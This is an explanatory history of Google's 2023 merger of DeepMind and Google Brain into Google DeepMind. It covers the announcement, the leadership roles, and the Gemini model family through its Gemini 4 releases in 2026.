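# The creation of Google DeepMind in April 2023 and its new leadership

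## Why did Google have two AI laboratories, and why did it join them in 2023?

On 20 April 2023 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, announced that the company would merge its two artificial intelligence laboratories into one unit called Google DeepMind. The laboratories were DeepMind, in London, and Google Brain, a team in Google's research division in California. Demis Hassabis, who had co-founded DeepMind, took charge of the new unit, and Jeff Dean, who had led Brain, became Google's chief scientist.

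### The two laboratories

Google had two AI laboratories because it started Google Brain itself and later bought DeepMind. Brain began in 2011 as a small group working on deep learning, in which a network of many layers of simple computing units learns a task from many examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Its most consequential work was the Transformer, a network design that researchers at Brain and elsewhere in Google published in 2017. The leading earlier designs read one word after another, but a Transformer takes in all the words of a passage at once and computes how much each word bears on the others. These calculations run in parallel, so engineers can train very large Transformers on very large amounts of text. This made the design the usual basis for large language models, which are AI systems trained on text to predict and produce language, such as those behind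 ChatGPT, where the T stands for Transformer.

Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) recalled that many people at the time regarded the idea as science fiction. Google bought the company in 2014 for more than $500 million, outbidding Facebook. DeepMind then became famous for AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and for AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Pichai said on a February 2023 earnings call that a million biologists had used DeepMind's database of 200 million proteins (Alphabet, 2023).

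Google left DeepMind largely to run itself. When Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, in 2015, DeepMind's results went into a segment called Other Bets, alongside businesses outside Google such as the self-driving car company Waymo. Brain's costs were included in Google Services, the segment that contains Search and YouTube, according to Alphabet's second-quarter results (2023). In July 2023 the host of The Verge's podcast Decoder said that the two groups had not necessarily been compatible or even focused on the same things, according to Podchaser's transcript. Google had little reason to choose between them while DeepMind worked on Go and proteins and Brain worked on language.

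The two laboratories also chose their projects in different ways. The Verge's *Inside Google's AI culture clash*, a newsletter from May 2023, called them "independent fiefdoms". Under Dean, researchers at Brain were largely free to follow their own interests and publish their results outside the company. Hassabis ran DeepMind from the top, assembling teams to work on problems he had chosen. Some of DeepMind's researchers complained about the layers of internal approval they needed before submitting a paper to a conference or journal.

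Both approaches had produced important results by 2022. But a laboratory where people pick their own projects struggles to put most of its staff and computers behind one very large model, and DeepMind's way of working suited that kind of effort better. This difference probably mattered more in 2023 than in 2014, because by then the leading language models needed big, coordinated teams.

The two laboratories were also rivals. According to The Verge, some Google employees complained privately that DeepMind cared more about marketing and hype than about breakthroughs the whole industry could use, such as the Transformer. DeepMind's leaders had spent years seeking more independence from Google.

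### The failed bid for independence

Alphabet ended long-running negotiations over DeepMind's legal status in late April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report from May 2021 summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). DeepMind's leaders had proposed several options, including a partial spin-out from Alphabet and a legal structure of the kind that non-profit groups use.

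Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) reports that DeepMind's managers made the request because they feared a single corporation controlling AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. A separate legal structure would have given them some protection if Alphabet's commercial interests conflicted with their own view of the risks. Instead they got a much weaker safeguard, an ethics board that would review DeepMind's work but be made up mostly of Google executives.

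Alphabet's reasons for refusing are less certain. Fudzilla presumed that Google wanted to keep control of the technology. This is plausible, since Pichai had described AI as key to the company's future and Alphabet had put billions into it. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* added that Google was covering DeepMind's large losses and badly wanted to make money from its research. A non-profit structure could have left Alphabet paying for the work with a weaker claim to the results.

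The refusal mattered two years later, when Pichai decided to reorganise. DeepMind was an ordinary part of Alphabet, without the separate legal structure that might have let it resist a merger or bargain over the terms.

### ChatGPT and the pressure on Google

OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a week it had more than a million users, and Carpenter (2022), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?*, was already asking what it meant for Google's main business. A search engine returns a list of links with advertisements among them, while a chatbot writes an answer. The worry was that if people came to prefer the answer, Google could lose visits and the advertising revenue that came with them.

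Google had the technology to build something similar. It had announced its own conversational language model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not released it to the public, which Wikipedia's *Gemini* attributes to caution. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* reports that Pichai later explained this caution at a public event, saying that Google faced a greater "reputational risk" than OpenAI did. People forgive a small company's experimental chatbot for mistakes that they would hold against the search engine they use every day.

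By mid-December, Google employees were raising ChatGPT at a company-wide meeting. On 21 December, *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (Hemmadi, 2022) relayed a New York Times report that Google's leadership had declared a "code red", and that one executive considered the response to such chatbots make or break for the company. In an interview reported by Search Engine Journal, Pichai laughed and said, "I did not issue a code red", but confirmed that he was pressing teams to move urgently on large language models. At the later event, he said ChatGPT had excited him because he "knew the window had shifted". These accounts differ about the mood inside Google and who used which words, but they agree that ChatGPT made its leadership hurry.

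In its hurry, Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023. In the promotional demonstration, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with taking the first picture of a planet outside our solar system. A different telescope had done so in 2004. On 8 February, after the press had picked up the error and Google had held an underwhelming presentation in Paris, Alphabet's shares fell by more than 7 percent, a loss of about $100 billion in market value. Investors were also reacting to Microsoft, which had shown a version of its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology the day before, so the error cannot account for the whole fall. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March, and Pichai announced the merger 30 days later.

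### What changed in Alphabet's accounts

DeepMind's place in Alphabet had begun to change before that announcement. On the earnings call of 2 February 2023, four days before Google unveiled Bard, Ruth Porat, then the chief financial officer, said that DeepMind would leave Other Bets because its research now supported every segment. From the first quarter of 2023, Alphabet would report it among its corporate costs, which belong to no single segment. Porat said that Alphabet brings an Other Bet into Google only when the business supports products and services there, or Alphabet as a whole. She cited as a precedent Chronicle, a cybersecurity business that had moved into Google Cloud.

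The merger also moved Brain's costs out of Google Services, one quarter after DeepMind's had left Other Bets. Alphabet explained in *An update on certain reporting and disclosure topics in our Q1 2023* (2023), published on the day of the announcement, that Google DeepMind would appear in corporate costs from the second quarter. The first-quarter figures therefore reflected only DeepMind's move, as Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2023), its quarterly report to the US securities regulator, confirms.

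In its first-quarter results, Alphabet (2023) restated the 2022 operating loss of Other Bets from $6.1 billion to $4.6 billion. The difference of about $1.4 billion does not measure what DeepMind cost, because Alphabet changed how it divides shared costs among its segments at the same time. That change had such a large effect that unallocated corporate costs for 2022 fell from $2.7 billion to $1.3 billion in the restated figures, even though DeepMind's costs had been added to them.

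The date of the February call matters more to the question of motive than the sums do. Pichai said on the call that DeepMind had been working more and more with the rest of the company "over the past few years", so some integration was under way before ChatGPT's release. But the call took place two months after that release, and Pichai spent much of his opening statement on language models. The accounts show that Alphabet was drawing DeepMind closer before it announced the merger, but they can't establish that it had planned a merger before ChatGPT.

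### Scarce computing power, or a reaction to OpenAI?

Hassabis has explained the merger mainly by a shortage of computing power. Training a leading language model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and two Google laboratories each training one would have to share the same supply. He told Fortune (2026) that even Google "didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects, meaning two separate efforts to build the most capable model possible. In The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, the leaders of Gemini, the joint model project that followed, also cited the need for a single focused operation with pooled resources.

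The duplication was visible from outside in the spring of 2022. At the end of March DeepMind published Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training), trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. About a week later Google Research published PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens. The Chinchilla paper's main finding was that, for a fixed amount of computing, developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. By that standard PaLM, which used several times as much computing as Chinchilla, was far too large for the amount of text it was trained on. DeepMind had worked out how to use computing more efficiently while Google Research was finishing a very expensive model on the older assumptions. A single team might still have made the same mistake, since the finding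 was new, but it could then have applied the lesson to a single budget.

Google also had limited room to solve the problem by spending more. On the February call, Porat said she expected capital spending in 2023 to be roughly the same as in 2022, with more for technical infrastructure and less for offices. The company was cutting about 12,000 jobs and slowing its hiring. Brian Kihoon Lee, a researcher at Brain, had begun asking in December 2022 whether the laboratory still had a purpose under such conditions. Google laid him off in January, and in April he published his essay on the question, *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023), on his site Modern Descartes. These constraints made the case for pooling the laboratories' resources stronger than it would have been in a year of generous budgets, though none of this is evidence that Pichai merged them to save money.

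Most journalists explained the merger as a response to competition. In *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, Alba and Love (2023) described it on the day it was announced as the company's latest move to avoid falling behind. The host of Decoder linked Pichai's decision to ChatGPT and to Microsoft's renewed challenge in search. *Does Google even want to win at AI?*, a 2026 discussion on the same podcast, recounted Pichai's similar explanation that Google had reacted slowly to ChatGPT and that he had made a huge change to create one central team.

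The shortage of compute is a good reason for the merger, but it does not explain the date well. Both laboratories had been training large language models since at least 2021, and when Alphabet turned down DeepMind's request for independence that year, it still kept them separate. ChatGPT is by far the most likely reason that duplicated work had become harder to accept by April 2023. But competition alone does not explain why Google chose a merger. Pichai could have set up a new product group, or picked one laboratory's model and told the other to support it. The shortage of compute explains why he wanted a single team to decide what to train.

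The two explanations are also connected. Compute was scarce because Google wanted a frontier model, and each generation of these models needs far more compute than the last. OpenAI had just made it more damaging for Google not to have one. Even Hassabis, in the Fortune account, treated the period after ChatGPT's release as a wake-up call, though he has a stake in the story, since the merger left him in charge, and he was speaking almost three years after it.

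The Verge reported in May 2023 that the timing of the merger announcement two weeks earlier had shocked employees in both laboratories, including senior people who had been hearing that a merger was probably at least several months away. If that is right, the idea was already circulating among senior staff, and Pichai acted sooner than they expected.

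## What did the announcement say, and who received which role?

Pichai and Hassabis explained the merger in three texts on 20 April 2023. Pichai's public post appeared on Google's blog in *Google DeepMind*, which is credited to both men. He also sent staff a longer, partly different memo, which CNBC obtained and printed in an article that the website Newsio republished. Hassabis wrote a note to DeepMind's employees, which DeepMind published on its blog.

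Pichai's two versions of the announcement share most of their sentences. In both, he gave Hassabis and Dean their new posts and put James Manyika, Google's senior vice president of technology and society, in charge of what remained of Google Research.

### How the three texts differ

Pichai promised only in the staff memo that Google DeepMind would "operate as a nimble, fast-paced unit". The same sentence refers to "clear points of connection" with Google Research and with the product areas, the divisions that build Google's products. Alongside a promise of safety, he told the public that the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI", so he wasn't hiding the wish for speed. He may have left the sentence out of the public version because he thought outsiders had no interest in how one part of Google would deal with another.

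A difference that mattered more to the people who stayed in Google Research was that Pichai told staff the division would go on doing fundamental and applied research, "including in AI and ML" (machine learning). His public post listed subjects such as quantum computing, health and climate, but the only kind of AI it listed was "responsible AI". Google still had AI researchers in two divisions after the merger, although Pichai gave only Google DeepMind the job of developing the most capable general systems. Someone who read only the public post could easily conclude that all of Google's other AI research was moving to Hassabis.

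Hassabis wrote more about the purpose of the work and the colleagues his staff would be working with. He used the term AGI, where Pichai wrote "general AI", and told employees that the unit had to move faster and "simplify the way we make decisions". Only his note, of the three, mentioned the unit's other leaders and its Scientific Board. He did not mention Dean's new title or the series of multimodal models (models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images) that Pichai had made Dean's first project. He asked his staff to read Pichai's message too, and they needed both because neither man had described the whole arrangement.

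The new teams were not all in place yet, and Pichai expected to spend the next few weeks setting them up. Hassabis acknowledged that employees would have "lots of questions" and pointed them to a company meeting the following day. These loose ends fit The Verge's report that the announcement came months earlier than senior staff had expected.

### What Pichai and Hassabis left out

The three texts contain no mention of OpenAI, ChatGPT, Gemini or Google's own chatbot, Bard. Pichai came closest to discussing competition when he wrote that "the pace of progress is now faster than ever before", but he did not say whose progress he meant.

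On the same day, other journalists joined Alba and Love in presenting the merger as a move to catch up. CNBC's article, in the copy on Newsio, described it as Google's latest reorganisation in response to developments since ChatGPT. Computing's *Alphabet merges AI research units DeepMind and Google Brain* described Google as "still seeking an edge", while The Next Web noted the rivalry between the two laboratories. SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023) cited a March report that they had already teamed up on a model to challenge OpenAI's GPT-4. Hassabis nearly confirmed such cooperation when he told staff that he, Pichai, Dean and Manyika had been coordinating their efforts "over recent months".

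The announcement did not mention OpenAI, but this is weak evidence of what Pichai was thinking. Companies seldom name a rival when they reorganise, and a memo to Google's staff was likely to leak, as this one did within hours. The journalists' explanation is also close to the one Pichai gave later.

Some readers looked for a hidden message in Hassabis's wording. In *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*, a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where the risks of AI are a major topic, one commenter singled out the phrase "Sundar is announcing" as carefully chosen. The thread also includes a guess that Hassabis had been "forced to fall in line", which is understandable given DeepMind's long campaign for independence. But the merger was Pichai's to announce, and Hassabis also called himself "incredibly excited to be leading this unit". A chief executive in his position would probably have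 written much the same thing whether or not he wanted the merger.

### The new structure

In the three texts, Pichai and Hassabis explicitly gave reporting lines for only two of the eight people in the table, Dean's to Pichai and Ghahramani's to Kavukcuoglu. "Unstated" means that neither of them gave that person's reporting line.

| Person | Post before the merger | Post after the merger | Reporting line |
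|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of DeepMind | Chief executive of Google DeepMind | Unstated; presumably Pichai |
| Jeff Dean | Senior vice president, Google Research and AI | Chief scientist of Google, serving both Google DeepMind and Google Research | Pichai |
| James Manyika | Senior vice president of technology and society | The same post, plus charge of Google Research | Unstated; Pichai since January 2022 |
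| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Vice president of research, DeepMind | Head of Google DeepMind's research leadership and of its Scientific Board | Unstated; presumably Hassabis |
| Zoubin Ghahramani | Vice president, Google Brain | Member of the research leadership team | Kavukcuoglu |
| Eli Collins | Vice president of products, Google Research | Vice president of product, Google DeepMind | Unstated; joined Hassabis's "leads team" |
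| Lila Ibrahim | Chief operating officer of DeepMind | Chief operating officer of Google DeepMind | Unstated |
| Shane Legg | Co-founder of DeepMind | Chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind, by May 2023 | Unstated |

None of the three texts names Ibrahim. DeepMind had earlier introduced her as its first chief operating officer in a post where Hassabis wrote that she would be "partnering with me" to manage the laboratory's growth. She still held the job seven weeks after the merger, when The Next Web interviewed her for *Inside Google DeepMind’s approach to AI safety* (2023). According to that article, she oversaw business operations and growth, with a strong focus on building AI responsibly. The World Economic Forum's undated profile *Lila Ibrahim* lists her functions as operations, governance and ethics, policy, communications, and people and culture. Hassabis probably left her out because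 her job wasn't changing. She remained chief operating officer until 2026, when she became chief AI readiness officer, according to Fortune (2026).

Hassabis's note mentions Legg by first name only, as one of the people who would decide the membership of the Scientific Board. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a public warning from May 2023, lists him among its signatories as "Chief AGI Scientist and Co-Founder" of Google DeepMind. It is unclear whether he received that title in the merger, but it distinguished him from Dean, who was now chief scientist to the same unit.

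DeepMind's executives kept most of the senior posts in the merger, which Pichai presented as a union of two leading research groups. Hassabis remained chief executive, Kavukcuoglu led research and Ibrahim ran operations. Ghahramani, the Brain vice president, joined a research team under Kavukcuoglu. Collins, who had product experience from Google Research, joined Hassabis's leadership team. On paper this looks more like Brain joining DeepMind than a merger of equals. Dean was the main counterweight to DeepMind's executives because he led the most important technical project and did not report to Hassabis.

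Google's product divisions still decided what to release, although Hassabis wrote of delivering "AI research and products" and now had a vice president of product. In a 2024 commentary, The Information called it a mistake that Pichai had given Hassabis the research teams but not oversight of how AI products reached the public. For example, the team behind Google's chatbot stayed in the search and advertising division until Pichai moved it that year.

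### Was Jeff Dean promoted?

Dean managed far more people before the merger than after it. He took charge of Google's AI work in April 2018, when the company split a job that had combined AI with search (Meyer, 2018, *Apple Just Poached Google’s AI Chief. Now Maybe Siri Will Get Smarter*). Google's profile *Jeff Dean* gives his title as senior vice president for Google Research and AI, which put him above both the Brain team and the rest of the research division. In April 2023 Pichai gave Brain to Hassabis and the rest of the division to Manyika.

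Pichai called Dean's post as chief scientist an "elevated role", and CNBC described the change as a promotion. But two unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg's Alba and Love that Dean was moving out of management and would not oversee large teams.

Both descriptions can be true. Dean gained a company-wide title and reported directly to the chief executive, but he lost the organisation he had run. Anonymous sources deserve some caution, but Pichai's own texts support them. He assigned both of Dean's former groups to other people and mentioned no team that Dean would keep.

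Pichai wrote that in this role Dean would "help set the future direction of our AI research" and lead the company's most critical technical projects in AI. Within those projects, Dean could presumably settle technical questions, such as how to design a model and what to train it on. He would also help choose the Scientific Board. If he disagreed with Hassabis or Manyika, he could take the matter straight to Pichai.

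As far as the texts show, Dean could not decide whom either unit hired, promoted or moved to another project. The researchers on his projects had managers who answered to Hassabis or Manyika. Pichai did not mention a budget for Dean or any authority to divide computing capacity between the units. So if Dean wanted more people on the multimodal models and Hassabis wanted them on biology, Dean would have had to persuade Hassabis or appeal to Pichai. In the public post, though not in the staff memo, Pichai described Dean as "working alongside Demis", which suggests they were equals but does not specify who would decide if they disagreed.

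Dean's standing among researchers meant he could rely on persuasion more than most executives could. In the 2026 interview published by The Transcript Desk, Kavukcuoglu recalled that Dean had come to London during the talks about buying DeepMind and asked to look at the code, and that they went through it together. Oriol Vinyals, another leader of the Gemini project, remembered working with Dean in Brain's early years. When they ran out of processors, Dean would change a number on an internal website and their capacity would double. By 2023, computing capacity was scarce, which limited that kind of informal power.

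Pichai does not seem to have forced the merger on Dean, either. In the same interview, Dean said he had written a half-page memo arguing that it was "silly to fragment our efforts". He was speaking three years later, about a project that had gone ahead, and arguing for joining the two teams doesn't mean he asked to give up managing one of them. Still, his account makes it hard to see the merger simply as a defeat for him.

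### Did James Manyika report to Dean?

CNBC reported, citing Pichai's memo, that Manyika would report to Dean. Pichai did not write this in the memo, which CNBC printed below the article. He wrote that Manyika would oversee Google Research, and that the division would continue its research "working closely with Jeff as Chief Scientist". The reporters may have taken this phrase to mean that Manyika would report to Dean, but it describes cooperation between a division and its scientific adviser.

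Manyika most likely continued to report to Pichai. He had done so since joining Google in January 2022 as its first senior vice president of technology and society, according to Fortune (2022), and Pichai did not announce any change. Manyika's responsibilities had grown earlier in 2023, when he took over a group of emerging technology projects from Clay Bavor, an executive who had left the company, as Alba and Love noted. CNBC's version, in which Manyika reported to Dean, is also hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's, because it would mean that Dean still oversaw all of Google Research.

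### The Scientific Board

The one new body in the announcement was the Scientific Board, which Hassabis said would "oversee research progress and direction of the unit". Kavukcuoglu would lead it, and its members would come "from across the orgs", which could mean only the two merging laboratories or could include Google Research as well. Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Legg from DeepMind, and Dean and Ghahramani from Google's side, were to settle the membership within days.

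Google DeepMind does not appear to have published the names of the board's members. Hassabis also did not say how often the board would meet, whether it could stop a project, or what would happen if it disagreed with him.

The board looks more like a steering committee than an independent check on the unit. Kavukcuoglu would be overseeing research that he also directed, and some of the most senior people responsible for that research were choosing the members. The two laboratories had each picked their own projects and now needed to agree on a single list, which a board with members from both could help them do. It would also have given Brain's researchers a voice in a unit under DeepMind's management.

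### Safety without a procedure

Pichai wrote that Google was creating the unit to ensure "the bold and responsible development of general AI", and that it would help the company build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Forms of the word "responsible" appear five times in each of his two texts and twice in Hassabis's note.

Neither Pichai nor Hassabis explained how merging the laboratories would make their systems safer. They announced no safety board, no test that a model would have to pass before release and no person with the power to delay a release. Hassabis gave the Scientific Board oversight of research, without mentioning safety. Pichai also kept "responsible AI" among Google Research's subjects, so at least some of its specialists would work outside the unit building the most powerful models.

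According to Alba and Love, the promise came a day after Bloomberg reported complaints from Google employees that the company was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT. A commenter on *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging* asked what would happen to DeepMind's safety team, and whether Google would now redirect it towards making chatbots polite. The three texts contain no answer.

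DeepMind had some procedures of its own, though Hassabis did not mention them. In the June 2023 article, The Next Web described an internal review committee of machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers and specialists in safety, security and policy. The committee met regularly to discuss changes to research areas and which projects needed outside advice. The laboratory also had written operating principles that ruled out work on autonomous weapons. In April, Pichai and Hassabis did not say whether these arrangements would now cover Brain's projects too.

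## What was the joint Gemini project, and did it deliver?

Gemini is the family of multimodal models that DeepMind and Google Brain began building together in early 2023, before Pichai merged them. The Information first reported the project that March. According to The Decoder's summary, work had begun only weeks earlier, after Bard failed to keep up with ChatGPT. Each laboratory had wanted to build its own competitor to GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month. But a person familiar with the situation said the computing power required left them "little choice but to work together". The two laboratories reportedly planned a model with a trillion parameters, trained on tens of thousands of Google's own AI chips, and Dean was already writing code for it.

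Dean, Hassabis and Manyika took the plan for a joint model to the company's board. Hassabis called it Titan, after Saturn's largest moon, and the team used that as a placeholder. Dean "wasn't a huge fan", he recalled in Google's (2024) history of the name. He suggested Gemini, Latin for "twins", in a comment on a shared document, and the team adopted it. The twins were Brain and DeepMind, but the team also liked the reference to NASA's Project Gemini, which prepared the way for the Moon landings. The press was already using the name in March, so Dean must have proposed it before the two laboratories merged.

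The "series of powerful, multimodal AI models" that Pichai gave Dean as a first project in April was almost certainly Gemini, since Google described Gemini in the same words a year later. The two laboratories had agreed to share a model before they merged, so the merger can at most have made an existing collaboration work better. Google's history wrongly puts the merger first and presents the models as the new unit's first mission, which gives the merger too much credit.

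### What each laboratory brought

Before Gemini, Dean was helping to direct PaLM, its successor PaLM 2, and Pathways. Pathways was a Google project to build one model for many tasks and the software to train it across thousands of chips. Vinyals was leading DeepMind's work on similarly general models. DeepMind also had a chatbot called Sparrow, a model called Flamingo that could answer questions about pictures, and Chinchilla. In the interview published by The Transcript Desk, Dean complained that these teams "weren't really collaborating".

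*Gemini: A Family of Highly Capable Multimodal Models* (2023), the project's technical report, shows that the team drew on work from both DeepMind and Google. DeepMind's Flamingo and two Google models, CoCa and PaLI, inspired Gemini's method for handling images. The team used the approach in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper to decide how much training data the largest models needed, and ran the training on Google's Pathways software. Gemini was trained on text, images, audio and video together from the start, whereas Flamingo's developers had attached an image component to a finished language model.

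This mixture is weaker evidence for the merger than it looks. DeepMind had published the Chinchilla and Flamingo papers in 2022, and Google's researchers had already tested Chinchilla's finding when they built PaLM 2. The two laboratories could read each other's papers without merging, so the merger mattered more for sharing chips than for sharing published research.

Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first models, needed so many chips that the team spread its training over several data centres. Google groups these chips, called TPUs, into pods of 4,096. The chips within a pod divided up the work of running the model. Different pods processed different batches of data, then combined the resulting adjustments to keep their copies of the model identical. Adding chips made failures more frequent, so the team kept spare copies of the model's current state in memory, which allowed faster recovery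 than periodic saves to disk. The largest training job spent 97 percent of its time on useful work, up from 85 percent for Google's earlier models. A laboratory with half as many chips would have had to train a smaller model or wait much longer.

Dean and Vinyals were the project's technical co-leads. They knew each other from Brain's early years, before Vinyals moved to DeepMind. Dean recalled that it was "organizationally complicated" to run large groups in London and California, eight hours apart. Hundreds of engineers from the two laboratories worked on the first Gemini, as did Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who came out of retirement to help.

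### The first releases

Pichai announced Gemini on 10 May 2023 at I/O, Google's annual developer conference, while the model was still in training. Google released the first version, Gemini 1.0, on 6 December, about seven and a half months after the merger. It came in three sizes. Google put the middle one, Pro, into Bard straight away and the smallest, Nano, into a phone. The largest, Ultra, had produced the headline results but did not reach the public until 8 February 2024.

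Google's main claim was that Ultra beat the best previous results on 30 of 32 benchmarks. One of these was MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, on which Ultra scored 90.04 percent. This made it the first model to pass the benchmark's 89.8 percent estimate for human experts. *Introducing Gemini*, Google's launch announcement, compared Ultra's results with those of GPT-4, whose published MMLU score was 86.4 percent.

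The two MMLU scores came from different methods. For the higher one, the Gemini team had Ultra reason through each question up to 32 times and took the most common answer if enough of the attempts agreed. OpenAI had given GPT-4 five sample questions and taken a single answer. With that simpler method, Ultra scored 83.7 percent, lower than GPT-4. Ultra did better on most of the other benchmarks, so Google had a model in the same class as GPT-4 nine months after GPT-4's release. That was real progress from Bard's position in March, but far from the decisive lead a reader might infer from "30 of 32."

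The demonstration video did more damage to Google's credibility. In it, Gemini appeared to watch a person draw and play games with objects, and to chat about it aloud in real time. Google then acknowledged that it had given the model still images from the footage and written prompts, and had shortened the answers. Gemini had produced the answers, but it could not yet hold the conversation viewers thought they saw.

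A worse embarrassment followed in February 2024, soon after Google renamed Bard as Gemini. Users who asked the chatbot for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 received images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-style uniforms. Google had tuned the image generator to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where that made no sense. It stopped the chatbot from generating pictures of people on 22 February. Kantrowitz (2025) recalled in *How Google Pulled Off Its Stunning, Rapid-Fire AI Turnaround* that Pichai called the episode "completely unacceptable" in a memo.

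*Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now 'fully awake'* (Bergen and Purnell, 2025) treated the image failure as a minor setback in the reorganisation under Hassabis. That is a little unfair to the merged unit, which did not yet run the chatbot.

### Gemini 3, and the model that never came

The project's clearest success came on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. It topped LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly warned colleagues to expect "rough" vibes for a while. OpenAI then declared a code red, as Google had done three years earlier in response to ChatGPT.

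Google lost this lead within months. At I/O in May 2026 it promised to ship Gemini 3.5 Pro the following month, then missed that date and another in mid-July. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, counted three missed deadlines. Three Google DeepMind engineers told her that Google had failed to prioritise coding. One traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting search and beating OpenAI at chat. By August 2026, Google's strongest released model ranked behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories, according to Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

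Pichai conceded much of this on Alphabet's second-quarter earnings call. According to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building* (2026), he said the next generation of models would require "much larger base models" and that Google needed to improve at coding. Google had already begun training Gemini 4. It does not appear to have released Gemini 3.5 Pro.

### How good is Gemini 4?

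Google released the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, to selected cybersecurity specialists on 30 September 2026 and to everyone else two weeks later. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its Intelligence Index, which averages nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Argon scored 50, behind five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the best of which scored 58.

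A day later Google announced Carbon, which scored 59 and took first place, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). But Carbon, too, was at first available only to selected users. Google opened it to paying customers on 10 November, a day after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2, which soon took the lead (Franzen, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*, 2026). Most people therefore had little or no chance to use Carbon while it was the top model. By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had also passed it, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

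Google responded on 18 November with Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. Neon scored 61, one point above Carbon's updated score, and ranked third behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). On Artificial Analysis' separate index for coding agents, Neon scored 59 against 58 for Fable 5.2, at less than half the cost per task. By that measure, Google had largely fixed the weakness that Pichai admitted in the summer. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) also promoted the model's lower cost.

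Other rankings disagree about how close Google is:

- **Preferred answers:** Carbon, Argon and Neon held the top three places on the text leaderboard of Arena, as LMArena is now called, on 22 November. 杨 (2026), in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, a Chinese news report, adds that Fable 5.2 led Arena's ranking for agents, with Neon second.
- **Professional work:** GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a benchmark of tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, called Neon "an impressive improvement" but "still overrated".
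- **General capability:** Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the combined index kept by the research group Epoch AI, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

People like Gemini's answers best, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's models tend to do better on long or difficult work. Gemini is a close third on most of these measures and often costs less.

### Did the merger speed Google up?

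Kantrowitz provides the best outside support for Pichai's promise of faster progress. He judged the centralisation of Google DeepMind "by far the most impactful change" in the company's recovery. Google DeepMind became what insiders called the "engine room", building the core models and supplying them to Search, Cloud and the other product divisions. A source at a rival laboratory told Kantrowitz that decisions "got made faster" as a result. A competitor has little reason to flatter Google, but it also has a limited view of how Google makes decisions.

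Kantrowitz wrote the week Gemini 3 came out, when almost all of Google's decisions looked good. Nine months later, Nolan described the same merged unit as stalled and burnt out. Anyone who credits the merged structure for Gemini 3 also has to explain its part in the delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro. Part of what Kantrowitz praised was also separate from the April 2023 merger, such as the move to Google DeepMind of hundreds of Search engineers who had belonged to neither laboratory.

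Higher spending is an obvious alternative explanation. Alphabet expected capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, about six times the 2023 figure. With that budget, Google could probably have built much better models under several different organisational structures.

Google also designs its own chips, so it depends less than its competitors on Nvidia's scarce supply. This helps explain how it could catch up, but not who leads, because Anthropic agreed in 2025 to use up to a million of the same chips and is now ahead of Google on most rankings.

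The returns of Noam Shazeer and Brin may also have mattered. Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, came back in 2024 in a deal that reportedly cost Google about $2.7 billion, and became a third co-lead of Gemini. He left for OpenAI in June 2026. One engineer described Brin to Nolan as "incredibly hands-on", and a founder can settle an argument over priorities that would otherwise take weeks.

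Nobody can separate these causes cleanly, because they arrived together and we can't observe how Google would have done with its laboratories apart. The closest comparison is with PaLM 2, which Google had largely built before the merger. Gemini Ultra was much better, but the team also trained it on a far larger scale, so the gap reflects the extra computing at least as much as the new organisation. Comparing Google with OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't isolate the merger's effect either, because those companies differ from Google in many other ways.

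The merger most likely helped with the first Gemini. The laboratories had already agreed to cooperate, but a single chief executive could hold them to that agreement when both wanted the same chips. Google had a model comparable to GPT-4 less than a year after the agreement. The case is much weaker for later models, because the 2023 decision matters less after years of spending and hiring.

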